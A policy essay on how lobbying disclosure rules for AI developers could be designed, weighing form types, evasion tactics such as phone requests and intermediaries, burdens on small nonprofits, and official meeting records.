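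The letter would add the exact definition and probably the company's reasons. If Company A defined damage as "direct physical damage", for example, a cyberattack that cost hospitals millions of dollars might not count, and a short summary could easily omit that wording. Company A might also explain that near misses happen every day and that reporting them all would make the serious ones harder to notice. Legislators should know that argument before they judge the request.

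None of the three forms asks for reasons, because that requirement would be the hardest to defend in court.

### How companies could evade each level

| Tactic | Side only | Side, clause and change | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | A menu prevents it, but the label reveals little | Easy: "clarify incident reporting" | Harder, since the official needs to understand the letter |
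| Asking by phone | Covered | Covered, in the company's own words | Missed |
| Filing late | Possible | Possible | Possible, with redaction as an excuse |
| Using an intermediary | Readers see only the association's side | Readers see the request but not who wanted it | Readers see the letter but not who wanted it |

The form can prevent most vague answers by asking for the current wording and the proposed wording. A company that has no proposed wording yet could choose from a list: delete the clause, cover fewer cases, cover more cases, allow more time, or allow less time. Company A would have to choose "cover fewer cases", which reveals much more than "clarify". A company could still hide its main request among 40 trivial ones, but a reader interested in incident reporting could search for the clause that covers it.

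Phone calls are the hardest problem, so a duty to summarise spoken requests should always come with a full-document rule. Company A might tell the committee's lawyer over dinner that near misses "create a lot of noise" and later claim that it asked for nothing. The law could define a request as anything a reasonable official would understand as asking for a change. But officials would often be the only witnesses, and some would not want to report a company they work with.

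When a developer proposes a whole bill, publishing the text is essential because a summary can omit important clauses. "Create a federal testing regime for frontier models" would have been an accurate summary of Anthropic's leaked draft, but it would not have revealed the preemption clause. The suggested rule therefore requires companies to upload draft bills and proposed amendments, but not routine correspondence. An Ontario bill described by the law firm Blakes would cover "any electronic communications made or received" while lobbying. That would leave fewer gaps, but readers would have to search through thousands of emails about scheduling.

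A developer has an incentive to file late whenever a few weeks of secrecy are worth more to it than avoiding the fine. A legislative committee could give the developer a reason to file quickly by declining to consider its lobbyists' amendments until its report was public. This would not work if a legislator presented an amendment as their own idea, unless the committee also asked legislators where their amendments came from.

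A trade association would have to file Company A's request as its own. Federal law already requires associations to name members that help fund and plan their lobbying. Applying that test to each bill would show whether Company A had helped plan the association's lobbying on Bill 210. It would not show what Company A said in the association's meetings, and requiring that disclosure would be much harder to defend as disclosure of lobbying. Think tanks are even harder to cover, because a developer that funds one already opposed to broad reporting duties may get the lobbying it wants without asking for anything.

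### The burden on small groups

A small charity that lobbies on 20 bills and changes its position once on each would file 40 reports. If reporting its side took five minutes each time, the charity would spend a little over three hours a year on the reports. Reporting the clause and the change it wants might add 15 minutes to each report, bringing the total to more than 13 hours. That would be a much greater burden for a charity with one part-time lobbyist than for Google. Most small groups would fall below the spending threshold and would only have to report their side.

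Legislators could exempt the smallest groups completely. In March 2026, a New York Senate committee approved a bill to exempt certain small nonprofits from registering as lobbyists (Burns, 2026, *NYS Senate Committee Approves Lobbying Law Changes*). But a company could fund a small nonprofit to lobby for it, so an exemption should exclude any group that gets a large part of its money from companies with an interest in the bill it is lobbying on.

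Not all small organisations oppose stricter reporting. Dick Mason, an unpaid lobbyist for the League of Women Voters, supported New Mexico's bill. The two lobbyists who criticised it to the Albuquerque Journal were professionals. A lobbyist with 20 clients would file many more reports than Mason, but could charge the clients for the work.

### Should officials publish the records instead?

Legislators and their staff could publish records of their meetings with lobbyists, as members of the European Parliament do. Companies would have nothing to file, and the records would include meetings with companies and executives who never registered, including those who rely on an exemption for part-time lobbyists. If officials also recorded what each visitor asked for, the public would have an account that the company did not write.

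However, officials also have reasons to write brief entries. A senator who adopted Company A's amendment might not want voters to know where it came from, and "meeting on AI policy" is the easiest entry to write. Legislative staff would also have to keep records for hundreds of organisations, while Company A would record only its own requests. In the United States, each legislature would have to impose the duty on its own members, who have usually been more willing to regulate lobbyists than themselves.

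Public hearings can also reveal positions, if the legislature holds them. Reinvent Albany found that none of the 759 bills New York's legislature passed in 2026 had received a public hearing, whereas California requires one for every bill. Position reporting would therefore add more in New York than in California, because journalists in New York often have no testimony to consult. Even in California, though, companies can skip the hearing and make their requests privately.

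Meeting records and company reports would work best together. If a committee's calendar showed a meeting with Company A on 10 March and the company had filed nothing by 12 March, an auditor would know whom to ask. If a legislature would accept only one of the two, meeting records would be better than reports that said only whether a company supported or opposed a bill, since a calendar shows who had access and when. A report that named the clause and the change the company wanted would be more useful than either, because people could examine the proposal before the vote.
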